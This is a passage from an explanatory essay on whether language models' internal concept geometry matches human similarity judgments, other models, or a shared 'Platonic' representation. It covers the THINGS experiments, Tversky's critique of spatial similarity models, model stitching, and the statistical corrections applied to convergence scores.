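| 7 billion | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The smallest model had a geometry about as human-like as the largest, but its answers were no better than guesses.

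This pattern helps explain an apparent disagreement about the effect of model size. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked each of 77 open models 35,000 two-choice questions about a set of 128 objects. They fitted a space to each model's answers and compared it with the human space from THINGS. Larger models matched people better (a correlation of 0.45 with the number of parameters). Linhardt and colleagues found no consistent effect of size on the vectors, but the answers in their experiment did improve with size, and Studdiford and colleagues used only answers.

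Instruction tuning was the strongest predictor of a human-like space in Studdiford's analysis. Some of this effect may come from models learning to answer the question properly, but not all of it can, because instruction tuning also raised the agreement of Qwen 7B's vectors from 0.66 to 0.79.

A large enough model's answers can match the human geometry well. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes an experiment in which Du and others had ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini Pro Vision make odd-one-out judgments about the THINGS objects. The paper reports that the 66-dimensional spaces fitted to the two models' choices strongly resembled the human one.

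### Which vector stands for the concept?

Comparisons that use activations also disagree, mostly because they take vectors from different places. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) used classic psychological data on 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture. They grouped the items by their vectors in more than 40 models and compared the groups with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models averaged about 0.45 with the starting vectors and 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large, a 2018 model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size.

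People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so Shani and colleagues then tested whether the vector for "robin" was closer to the one for "bird" than the vector for "penguin" was. The correlations with human typicality ratings were weak, at 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models that generate text. The researchers concluded that language models capture the boundaries of categories but miss much of their internal structure.

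The correlations may be weak partly because the vector for "bird" was used as the centre of the category. The word occurs in different sentences from "robin" and "penguin", so its vector may not lie in the middle of theirs. Measuring each bird's distance from the average vector for all the birds would also be a reasonable test of typicality and could give a different result.

Shani and colleagues also report that the models balance compression against meaning more efficiently than people do. Their score adds the information a grouping retains about each item to the spread of the vectors within each group. They call this spread "distortion", in a different sense from the one used here. But they grouped the models' vectors with a clustering method designed to minimize that spread, which gives the resulting groups a built-in advantage over human categories scored on the same vectors. The result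 is therefore weak evidence for a difference between minds and models.

Iaia and colleagues also found that older, simpler models matched human similarity judgments more closely. The correlation between human and model distances was 0.53 for word2vec, 0.37 for a large German BERT and only 0.14 for a German GPT-2. But they took BERT's and GPT-2's vectors from the input embedding table, before any layer had processed them.

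Xu, Zhang and colleagues got the opposite ranking by letting the model infer the concept first. They showed Llama 3 70B some descriptions with the matching words, followed by a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite". They then took the vector from which the model would produce "moon". Similarities between these vectors correlated at 0.78 with human ratings of word pairs, compared with 0.46 for fastText, a relative of word2vec. Shani's and Iaia's results therefore show that the starting vectors are a poor place to look for a human-like geometry, not that large language models lack one.

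On the odd-one-out triplets from THINGS, Llama's vectors predicted 52.4 percent of people's choices and fastText's predicted 43.5 percent. Chance is 33.3 percent, and the upper limit, based on agreement between people, is about 67.7 percent. Llama covered a little over half the distance from chance to that limit.

### What text leaves out

Llama made the most errors on triplets where people relied on colour or texture. The people saw photographs, while the model had only descriptions, which may explain some of the gap. But a similar gap appears when people and models both respond to words.

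*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares human ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings by GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini. The models answered the same questions people had answered in earlier studies, such as how exciting a flower is, or how much people experience it by smell. For each question and model, the paper tests whether the model's ratings were less similar to a person's than other people's ratings were.

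| Kind of question | Example | Comparisons in which the model was no less similar |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sensory nor motor | How exciting is it? | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory | How much do you experience it by smelling? | 4 of 24 |
| Motor | How much do you experience it through actions of the torso? | 2 of 20 |

Only GPT-4 passed any sensory or motor question. It was trained on images as well as text, and it improved most over GPT-3.5 on questions related to vision. The strength of a question's relation to vision explained 70 percent of the variation in improvement, compared with 26 percent for Gemini and PaLM. This suggests that training on images helped but doesn't prove it, since the newer models differ from the older ones in many other ways.

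Studdiford and colleagues found no benefit from training on images, and a small disadvantage after controlling for other differences between the models. They tested few image-trained models, so the estimate is uncertain. The two results are compatible, because a model could learn more about the colour of bananas without changing which objects it groups together.

Agreement on ratings doesn't guarantee agreement on geometry either. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) compared people and models on sentences containing sarcasm, slang and other figurative language. The models matched people's ratings of individual sentences fairly well, but they matched the relations between sentences, measured with RSA, considerably less well, and less closely than people matched each other.

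A single property can also account for a substantial part of the match between models and people. Iaia and colleagues removed from the models' vectors whatever a linear formula could predict from a word's concreteness, which is how much it refers to something people can perceive. The correlations with human distances fell by 20.6 percent on average. Removing word length, word frequency or similarity of spelling had much smaller effects.

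### How far people agree with each other

People often disagree about triplets, so no model can predict every choice. The limit on how well a model can predict them is called the noise ceiling or reliability ceiling, and it applies to correlations too. If the average ratings of two separate groups of people correlate at 0.81, a model that matched the true averages exactly would be expected to correlate at only √0.81 = 0.9 with either group, so a score of 0.85 would be close to the ceiling.

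The ceiling treats all disagreement as noise, but some of it comes from people organising concepts differently. In 2004 Ji, Zhang and Nisbett studied triplets such as monkey, panda and banana. Americans tended to group the monkey with the panda because both are animals, while Chinese participants more often grouped it with the banana because monkeys eat bananas. "Cat", "rat" and "meow" can likewise be grouped by category or by relationship.

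Suppose that half of a group of people always pair the monkey with the panda and the other half always pair it with the banana. Using Iaia's method, these are the distances:

| Pair | First half | Second half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey and panda | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Monkey and banana | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Panda and banana | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average puts the monkey in the middle of a straight line, like the three towns A, B and C, but nobody in the group has this geometry. A model that perfectly matched either half of the group would be distorted relative to the average. The average would also look the same if each person chose between the two pairings by flipping a coin.

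A researcher needs several judgments from each person to tell these cases apart. Linhardt and colleagues took another approach and checked whether a model's distances are less clear-cut where people disagree. They found only a weak relation, with correlations below 0.4. Some models matched the majority as often as the average person did, but even these were poor at reflecting how divided people were.

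Similarity judgments also vary with expertise. In the 1990s, Medin and others asked tree experts to sort trees into groups. Taxonomists followed the scientific classification, but landscapers often grouped trees by their use in landscaping. Differences between languages also vary by domain. In 2020, Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan compared the neighbourhoods of about 1,000 word meanings in 41 languages. The neighbourhoods of number and kinship words were similar across languages, but those of words for natural kinds and artefacts were much less so. The study used word vectors computed from text rather than judgments, so it is only indirect evidence about how speakers think, but it suggests caution about generalising from Suresh's reptiles and tools to all languages.

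### Do judgments form a metric space?

All these methods assume that similarity behaves like distance. The psychologist Amos Tversky challenged this assumption in 1977.

People's similarity judgments can depend on the order in which two things are compared. Tversky asked 69 people whether they preferred to say that North Korea is similar to China or that China is similar to North Korea, and 66 chose the first. People also gave higher similarity ratings when the less prominent country came first.

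Similarity judgments can also break the triangle inequality. In Tversky's example, Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba is similar to Russia because of their politics at the time, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all.

Finally, judged similarity can depend on which other items are present, whereas the distance between two points does not. Tversky had people choose the country most similar to Austria from a list of three:

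| Choices | Sweden | Hungary | Third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, Hungary, Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Sweden, Hungary, Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

When the options were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, people tended to match Austria with Sweden, because the other two were communist. When Norway replaced Poland, they grouped the two Nordic countries together and Austria with Hungary. Tversky proposed that people compare lists of features instead of positions in a space. In his model, similarity rises with the features two things share and falls with the features only one of them has. Features of the thing being compared can count for more than those of the thing it is compared with, which explains the asymmetry in similarity judgments.

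Defenders of spatial models can accommodate each of these findings. To explain the asymmetry, Krumhansl proposed in 1978 that judged dissimilarity also depends on how crowded the space is around each item:

judged dissimilarity of a to b = distance + α × crowding around a + β × crowding around b

If α and β differ, the similarity judgment changes with the order in which the two items are compared, although the distance between them stays the same. Others treat the asymmetry as a bias towards prominent items. Either way, the reference geometry is inferred from the judgments rather than given directly by them.

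The triangle inequality is easier to restore. Suppose the dissimilarities are 1 for Jamaica and Cuba, 1 for Cuba and Russia, and 5 for Jamaica and Russia. These violate the inequality because the path from Jamaica to Russia through Cuba is shorter than the direct one. Adding 3 to each number gives 4, 4 and 8, which satisfy the inequality and keep the pairs in the same order. But the largest distance is now only twice the smallest, instead of five times. Any distortion factor calculated from these numbers would depend on the constant added, while RSA on ranks would not, so RSA on ranks is safer for judgments of this kind.

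A spatial model can account for context by giving each dimension a weight that changes with the comparison, as Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces do. For example, politics would count for more when Poland is on the list. People then have a different geometry for each context instead of a single one. Odd-one-out experiments deal with this by averaging people's judgments of each pair across many different third items, so the resulting distances describe similarity in the context of that collection of items.

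A later objection is that a space with few dimensions can't reproduce some human similarity judgments. Tversky and Hutchinson pointed out in 1986 that in similarity ratings of 20 fruits and the word "fruit", "fruit" was the nearest neighbour of 18 of the fruits. On a flat map, a point can be the sole nearest neighbour of at most five others, and in the three dimensions that Suresh and colleagues used, of at most twelve. A language model's space has enough dimensions to avoid this problem.

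Symmetric distances between a model's concept representations can't by themselves reproduce an asymmetric human similarity judgment, though the model's answers might. A mismatch between the distances and human judgments can therefore come from measuring similarity as distance rather than from how the model organises the concepts.

### Errors that people share

People's sense of where places lie is also systematically wrong. In 1978, Stevens and Coupe asked Americans for the direction from one city to another. Most placed San Diego west of Reno, although it lies to the east. They proposed that people remember which state a city is in and where the states lie. Because California is mostly west of Nevada, people would infer that a Californian city is west of one in Nevada.

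The psychologist Barbara Tversky found in 1981 that people also line up continents in memory, placing Europe directly across from the United States and South America directly below North America. Many therefore believe that Philadelphia is further north than Rome, when it is further south. Even judged distances between real places can be asymmetric. In experiments by Sadalla and others, people judged ordinary places to be closer to a landmark than the landmark was to those places.

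A model that put San Diego west of Reno would be distorted relative to the map but would match human judgments. It could have learned the mistake from people's writing, or it could make the same mistake independently if it stored cities mainly by state. Gurnee and Tegmark could not rule out a similar regional hierarchy in Llama 2.

For most pairs of cities, people's judgments roughly match the map, so a high correlation with human judgments doesn't show whether the model follows people or the map. Pairs where the two differ are more informative. A researcher could test whether a model's errors go in the same direction as people's for pairs like San Diego and Reno, and compare the results with those for equally distant pairs that people place correctly.

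Sharing the human error is a success if the model is meant to represent human memory, but a fault if it is used to plan a trip.

### Training a model to match people

If the human arrangement is the standard, we can also train a model to meet it. In 2023, Muttenthaler and others took image vectors from existing vision models and learned a matrix that changed the vectors so that their similarities predicted people's odd-one-out choices in THINGS. Matching the choices alone disturbed the finer relations between similar images and made the vectors less useful for other tasks. They then added a second goal, to preserve these local relations. The new vectors were better for learning categories from a few examples and for detecting unusual images.

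A matrix can help when examples are few, even though it adds no information about an image. Common learning methods then rely more on the directions in which the vectors vary most, so the distances influence what they learn. With enough examples, a classifier could learn the same adjustment itself. The improvement suggests that the human arrangement is useful as well as familiar, at least for categories that people chose.

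In a follow-up first released in 2024, Muttenthaler and others trained a teacher model on human similarity judgments and used it to generate similarity judgments for a much larger set of images. They then trained other vision models to reproduce the teacher's similarities. After this training, the models matched people's judgments more closely at several levels of detail, reflected people's uncertainty better and performed better on unfamiliar kinds of images.

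Linhardt and colleagues suggest using word triplets to train language models in a similar way. A language model can also become more human-like without training on similarity judgments. *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (2026) describes models that learned from concepts instead of only exact tokens. Their sentence similarities matched human ratings better than the comparison models' did, and the match improved as training gave more weight to concepts. The ratings were not the training target, so they still provide an independent test.

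Once a model has been trained on human triplets, a high score on similar triplets mainly shows that the training worked. It is no longer evidence that learning from text or images leads to a human-like geometry. Testing the model on new objects can show whether the learned arrangement generalises, and comparing that arrangement with feature norms or ratings can show whether it extends beyond the triplet task. The score may also stop predicting other abilities. Among the models that Studdiford and colleagues tested, those with more human-like spaces tended to do better on a set of difficult reasoning tasks (a correlation of 0.74), but training directly on triplets may not improve reasoning.

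Training on human judgments also teaches a model people's mistakes. A model that learned city locations from the people in Stevens and Coupe's experiment would place San Diego west of Reno, when it is actually east. This error would raise the model's score for matching human judgments.

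## Can another model be the standard?

A second model provides a set of distances without any map, corpus or survey. A researcher can record both models' representations of the months, divide one set of distances by the other and compute a distortion factor from the ratios. But the factor is the same whichever model is the reference, so it only measures how much the models differ. To call one of them distorted, we need a further reason to trust the other, such as that it is an earlier version of the same model, that it performs better, or that researchers already understand its structure.

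### An earlier version of the same model

After instruction tuning, developers usually train a language model to give the answers that people prefer (preference training). The versions before and after preference training are easier to compare than two unrelated models, because the later version starts from the earlier one and has the same layers and dimensions.

In *MENTIS*, Saha, Raina and colleagues (2026) compared four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with their preference-trained versions. They used 20,439 prompts about values and grouped the results by concepts such as justice, peace and war. They measured torsion, roughly how much the activations rotate from one layer to the next, rather than distances between concepts. To compute it, they tabulated how each dimension in one layer varies with each dimension in the next, and kept only the part of the table that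 changes sign when rows and columns are swapped.

Preference training shifted torsion more for normative concepts, such as justice, than for factual ones (1.74 versus 1.47 on average). The largest shift was for "war", which the benchmark classes as factual. For individual prompts, the shifts were between 0.002 and 0.008 on a baseline of 0.97 to 0.99, which is less than 1 percent. Comparing a model with itself gave values below 0.0001, so the shifts weren't numerical noise. Harmless prompts showed larger shifts than harmful ones in all four pairs.

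*GRAFT* describes an experiment nearly identical to the one in *MENTIS*, with the same prompts and several identical scores, but reports that torsion was 20 to 46 times larger for normative concepts than for factual ones. In *MENTIS*, the ratio of the average shifts is about 1.2. The papers may measure torsion differently, but the size of the difference between normative and factual concepts is uncertain until someone explains the discrepancy.

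Saha and colleagues state that they haven't shown any effect on behaviour. A researcher could test for one by copying activations from one version into the other and checking whether the answers change. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) instead describes an experiment that switched off the usual training on text, trained a model only to make certain differences between its representations parallel, and then separately tested how well it drew inferences. This design can show that training on geometry changes behaviour. But the training alters weights throughout the model, so attributing the change to the parallel arrangement would require a comparison with equally strong training towards a scrambled geometry.

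Even a change that affects behaviour need not be a distortion. *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026) compares models before and after training on people's ratings of how they experience things through the senses and movement. The training brought the models closer to people, but more for some words than for others. When words are ranked by how well the models match people, the rankings before and after training are almost uncorrelated. Training in a question-and-answer format mostly preserved the old ranking but brought little improvement. If the earlier version were the standard, the training that brought the models closer to people would count as more distorting than the training that barely helped.

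Similarly, if further training gave GPT-2 small an even spacing of years, the new curve would match the calendar but be distorted relative to the old curve. The earlier version is a sensible standard when something else depends on it. For example, a company that has fitted a probe to the old activations needs to know whether the new ones still have the arrangement the probe relies on.

### A model that performs better

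A model that predicts text better than another doesn't necessarily have the more accurate geometry, because it can be better overall and still do worse on the months. Performance also doesn't fully determine the distances. As we saw, stretching an axis changed the cosines but not the outputs.

Model stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi introduced in 2015, compares what two networks can do with each other's representations. A researcher takes the first layers of network B and the last layers of network A and joins them with a stitching layer, usually a single linear map. The weights from A and B stay fixed, and only the stitching layer learns. The result is

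stitching penalty = error of the stitched network − error of A

A performs as well with B's layers as with its own if the penalty is zero, and better if it is negative.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, applied this to image classifiers and compared it with CKA:

| How the networks differ | CKA | Result of stitching |
|---|---|---|
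| Random starting weights | varies, sometimes 0 | error rises by at most 3 points |
| Training with or without labels | 0.35 to 0.9 | error rises by at most 5 points |
| Amount of training data | sometimes 0 | layers trained on more data reduce the error |
| Width | 0.7 to 0.9 | layers of the wider network reduce the error |

In the last two rows, stitching in the wider network's layers improved the narrower network, but stitching in the narrower network's layers did not improve the wider one. CKA is symmetric, so it can't show which network has the better layers.

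A low penalty is weak evidence about distances, however, because the stitching layer can learn to undo a stretched axis. For the same reason, the improvements in the table must come from correcting something that no linear map could fix, such as the weaker network's failure to extract some information.

*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) derives a limit on the error after stitching from the agreement between two networks' similarity matrices. Networks with closely matching geometries should therefore stitch well, though networks with quite different geometries can too.

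A researcher could make the test stricter by allowing the stitching layer only to rotate the points and enlarge them uniformly. Success would then show that A's upper layers can work with B's relative distances as they are. It still wouldn't prove that A's own distances are the same, because the upper layers may respond the same way to several arrangements.

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found signs that this happens even with ordinary stitching. In small image networks, they connected a late layer of one network to a much earlier layer of another and still got high accuracy. They suspect that the stitching layer produces a different representation from the one the receiving layers normally get, but one that leads to similar results.

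Stitching may not even require shared information. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) stitched networks trained on entirely different tasks and kinds of data into image classifiers. They did the same with clustered random noise. This probably works because, when each category has its own cluster, a linear map can send that cluster to a place the upper layers associate with the category. Bansal and colleagues found that an untrained network stitches badly, but this control doesn't rule out stitching without shared information, since an untrained network doesn't sort images into such clusters.

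*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) traces the failure to invariances, the changes in an input that a network ignores. Ordinary stitching can join a classifier that ignores colour to one that ignores shape without a loss in performance. A version of the method that accounts for invariances did distinguish networks that relied on different cues.

A good translation between two models' representations also doesn't show that their individual concepts match, for example that both have a separate component for the month of the year. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to split representations into separate concepts. They then tested whether one model's vectors could be translated into another's, and whether the concepts matched one to one. Training for either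 property did not reliably produce the other.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that produce the same output in different ways. Each network draws a single picture by taking in a pixel's position and distance from the centre and outputting that pixel's colour. The pixels are the only possible inputs, so the picture shows the network's entire behaviour. The activity of each hidden neuron can also be shown as a picture.

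The reference network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. Visitors chose one or more of 15 pictures as parents, and the program altered those pictures' networks to produce the next generation. One line of descent produced a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote that network in regular layers without changing what it computed. They then replaced its weights with random ones and trained it by gradient descent, the usual method, to reproduce the skull pixel by pixel. The resulting picture looked identical to the original.

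The two networks were very different internally. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in early layers, and separate neurons corresponded to the shape of the skull, the eyes and the mouth. In the copy, most neurons showed irregular patches, and symmetry appeared only in the output. Changing one weight in the bred network could open the mouth or make an eye wink, whereas changing one in the copy warped the skull in meaningless ways. The researchers call the copy's representation fractured, because it handles one regularity in several disconnected places, and entangled, because features that should vary separately change together.

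Kumar and colleagues argue that a network's representation matters even if every pixel is right, because it affects what the network can learn next. For example, a network that represents symmetry once can reuse it for a new face. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) similarly distinguishes representations that are equivalent in their observed outputs from ones that also respond alike to interventions. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) provides some evidence on later learning, and so a reason besides tidiness to prefer orderly representations. It compares networks with orderly and disorderly representations that draw the same images, and reports that the orderly ones are better at retaining what they know when they learn something new.

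Kumar and colleagues checked whether the copy's features would look orderly along other directions, using principal component analysis and random combinations of weight changes, and the disorder remained. A bias in the comparison is harder to remove. Breeding works by changing weights, and visitors chose among the results, so networks in which such changes produced appealing pictures had an advantage. Nobody selected the copy for this property, so its worse performance when researchers change its weights is unsurprising.

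The contrast is also less sharp than the two skulls suggest:

- *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a repeat of Picbreeder with AI models choosing the pictures. The resulting skull network was much less fractured than the trained copy, but it had no separate controls for features such as the mouth or eyes.
- *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent does find orderly solutions for a narrow range of network depths and connection patterns, so the training method alone doesn't explain the disorder.

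A network that draws a skull is also very different from a language model, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they used a toy problem. As a hint that language models have the same defect, they mention that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, a mistake GPT-4 no longer made. A fractured representation could cause such failures, but so could other things, and we can't infer anything about distances from them.

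The bred network came from visitors choosing pictures they liked, not from a specification, and researchers found its orderly structure afterwards. The argument for calling the copy defective depends on the skull's symmetry, which is a fact about the picture. The bred network shows that a network can draw this picture and represent its symmetry internally. Without that example, we could not rule out that the copy's disorder was unavoidable, as distortion is in a flat map of the Earth.

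### When untrained models look alike

Closeness to another model can be as hard to interpret as distance from it. In a paper from May 2026, Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, studied 16 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They gave the models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness, and compared the vectors at the last token of each problem. For the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters, they also compared untrained versions with random weights:

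| Average over pairs of models | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap | 0.592 | 0.435 |

The untrained models had learned nothing about the problems, yet they were more alike than the trained ones. Usama and Chang attribute this to shared architecture. All the models pass information along a residual stream, normalise their vectors and let each token draw only on earlier ones. Random layers of this kind probably preserve some of the similarity between inputs, so two problems that share many words may be close together in both models. On this view, training makes the models less alike as each develops its own way of processing the text.

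Part of the high CKA may come from how the score is calculated. If each model placed the 800 problems at unrelated random points in 3,000 dimensions, CKA would still be about 0.79, because random points in so many dimensions are almost equally far apart, and two sets of nearly equal distances match well. This can't explain the neighbour overlap, which would be below 1 percent for unrelated points, so the untrained models seem to share some structure.

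The result also varies by layer. Elsewhere in the paper, trained models have a CKA of 0.944 in the middle layers, which is higher than the untrained average. The figures therefore show that a high CKA between two trained models doesn't prove that they learned the same thing, but not that training makes models less alike at every depth.

The problem is worse for a small domain. Suppose two models represent the twelve months as unrelated random vectors with 2,048 numbers each. For the same reason, their CKA would be about 0.99 and their distortion factor only about 1.1. If one model then learned the yearly cycle, the factor would rise. A researcher who used the other model as the reference would conclude that learning the cycle had distorted the representation of the months.

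Comparing the score with one computed on shuffled months would expose this case. But similarities that come from architecture depend on the inputs, so shuffling removes them. To detect them, the researcher also has to compare untrained versions of both models.

### What a score against one model supports

Suppose the months in two trained models have a distortion factor of 3 relative to each other. The bound that linked the world, the text and the model implies that the two models' factors relative to any common reference, such as the calendar, multiply to at least 3. At least one model must therefore distort that reference by a factor of at least √3, or about 1.7. The two models can't both be faithful to it, but the factor between them doesn't show which one is distorted.

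Evidence about one of the models can show whether the other is distorted. If the first distorts the calendar by a factor of no more than 1.2, the second must distort it by at least 3 ÷ 1.2 = 2.5. The calendar is then the standard, and the first model only links the second to it. Without such evidence, the score supports only the claim that, at these layers and with these prompts, the models' relative distances between months differ by up to a factor of 3.

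Whether that difference is large depends on how much the geometry varies by chance. Retraining the first model from different random starting weights would give a baseline. If two such copies also differed by a factor of about 3, we could not conclude anything specific about the second model from the score.

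## Do models converge on one geometry, and would that make it the standard?

When two models represent the months differently, the distortion factor between them doesn't show which one is distorted. If a hundred separately trained models matched and one didn't, most people would suspect the one that didn't. Some researchers think capable models are converging in this way. Their shared geometry would give a standard for every concept, even justice and mercy, but only if the models matched on distances and the match were evidence that the distances are right.

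### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different data, for different purposes, or from images instead of text. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows on a wall. The training data correspond to the shadows, and the models are supposed to be recovering the objects that cast them. The hypothesis therefore claims both that models become alike and that what they come to share reflects the world behind their data.

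Huh and colleagues define a representation as a function f that gives every input a vector, and they characterise it by its similarity matrix, which they call a kernel:

K(i, j) = f(xᵢ) · f(xⱼ)

Two models are aligned to the extent that their kernels, or tables of similarities between inputs, are alike. The models can take different kinds of input. If each photograph in a collection has a caption, the rows and columns of a vision model's table for the photographs correspond to those of a language model's table for the captions.

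"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared the representations of 78 vision models on photographs of places, scoring their similarity by mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. It also measured how well each model did on a range of other visual tasks. The models that did well had similar representations, while the weak ones differed more from one another. The paper then compared language models with vision models, using images from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more closely it matched the vision models. Language models that more closely matched DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions, also did better on common-sense questions and mathematical problems.

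The scores were low, however. The highest was 0.16 out of a possible 1, which means that an item had on average 1.6 of its ten neighbours in common across the two models. Chance alone would produce a score of about 0.01 among 1,024 pairs of images and captions, so the agreement is real. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a major difference.

### How one world could produce one geometry

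Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect models to converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than work for only a few. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. And networks tend to settle on simple solutions, which leaves large models with fewer ways to differ.

They also prove that convergence happens in an idealised world, which consists of a sequence of separate events. Each event has exactly one picture and one word, and no two events share either. A learner sees two pictures and has to decide whether they come from events close together in time or from two random moments. Researchers call a network trained in this way a contrastive learner. The argument has three steps:

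1. The learner does best when the dot product of two vectors equals the logarithm of the odds that the pair is a close one, up to a constant. This works out as the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two pictures plus a constant: f(a) · f(b) = PMI(a, b) + c.
2. Two pictures occur close together exactly as often as the two events behind them, and so do the two words. The PMI is therefore the same for pictures, words and events.
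3. A learner trained on pictures and another trained on words end up with the same table of dot products, except perhaps for c.

The squared distance between f(a) and f(b) is f(a) · f(a) + f(b) · f(b) − 2f(a) · f(b), and c cancels out. Every distance is therefore the same for both learners, and the distortion factor between them is 1. The proof requires that a table of dot products can reproduce the PMI values exactly.

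It also depends on every event having its own picture and its own word. Suppose that photographs show robins only in gardens and penguins only on ice, equally often, while a text calls both of them "bird". In the photographs, robins occur with gardens four times as often as chance predicts and never with ice. In the text, "bird" occurs with "garden" and with "ice" equally often, at twice the chance rate. More text of the same kind would never restore the distinction between robins and penguins. Huh and colleagues note that words can't fully convey a total solar eclipse and that a picture can't fully convey a belief in freedom of speech. They suggest that models will agree only up to a limit set by the information their inputs share. In line with this, language models matched vision models better when the captions were more detailed.

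The paper also notes that robotics has not shown the same convergence, and that a system built for one narrow task may do better with a shortcut that has little to do with reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that PMI is the target for real models. PMI tables may differ between datasets, and between text and images. A model has at most a few thousand dimensions in which to reproduce a table for billions of items, and nobody has shown that such tables are simple enough for this. Many contrastive systems also adjust a scaling factor during training, which changes the best solution. It is also unclear how PMI relates to models that aren't contrastive learners, which include most language models. The proof shows that one world can produce one geometry, but we can't use it to calculate where a given language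 model should place the months.

### Scores that rise with the size of the models

The proof concerns all distances, but the experiments measured only neighbours. Scores that depend on the whole geometry, such as CKA, also tended to rise with model size, but *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that they can rise this way even when two models have nothing in common.

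One cause is width, the number of dimensions. For two unrelated sets of n random points, spread equally in all d dimensions, CKA is about d ÷ (d + n). With 1,024 points, this gives 0.43 for 768 dimensions and 0.80 for 4,096. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so their chance level is lower, but it can still rise with width. Neighbour overlap has a chance level of k ÷ (n − 1) at any width.

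The other cause is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304. Deeper models are therefore more likely to get a high score by chance.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling:

1. They compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
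2. They assign the captions to the photographs at random, using the same shuffle for all layers, and again keep the highest score.
3. They repeat this many times and find the threshold that chance exceeds only 5 percent of the time.
4. The corrected score is (observed score − threshold) ÷ (1 − threshold), or 0 if the observed score is below the threshold.

With a threshold of 0.3, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.29, and a perfect score remains 1.

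They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, with the same kind of Wikipedia data that Huh and colleagues had used. For each score, they then calculated its correlation with the capability of the language model:

| Score | Correlation before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

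A version of CKA that counts only nearby items showed no agreement after the correction. The models thus increasingly had the same items as neighbours, but not the same distances between them. Gröger and colleagues found the same contrast between CKA and neighbour overlap for videos. They propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on shared neighbourhoods. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since models with the same geometry would also have the same neighbours.

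Usama and Chang found that untrained language models looked alike when they processed the same text. Comparing images with captions also avoids most of this problem, because a photograph and its caption have no raw input in common.

### Can the correction hide a trend?

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, October 2026) replies that CKA may have lost its trend because of the way Gröger and colleagues corrected it. Their correction takes its threshold from the best shuffled score over all pairs of layers. For CKA, that score comes from the layers with the highest chance level, whose activations spread over the most directions. The best real score may come from other layers, and the threshold may grow faster than the score as models get larger. For example, if a small model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.20 and a large one scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.45, the corrected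 scores are 0.38 and 0.27, which reverses their order.

Shi and colleagues found such losses and reversals in three of four families of language models. The table shows the rank correlation between a model's size and its CKA with vision models:

| Family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

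In the Pythia family, CKA rose about four times as fast as the threshold, so the trend remained after correction. When the researchers fixed the layer in advance, at either the middle or the last, the corrected trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that whether the whole geometry converges is still an open question.

I find this convincing as a criticism but weak as evidence for convergence. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, so any trend could easily be chance. Shi and colleagues had also predicted that the LLaMA-1 trend would keep its sign if they corrected each pair of layers before choosing the best one, but it reversed again. The trends also depend on how the researcher prepares the vectors. Huh and colleagues clip extreme activations before scaling the vectors to length 1. Without clipping, the trends in the middle layers of BLOOMZ changed from 0.70 to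 −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap, so even the evidence for shared neighbourhoods is less secure than the first table suggests.

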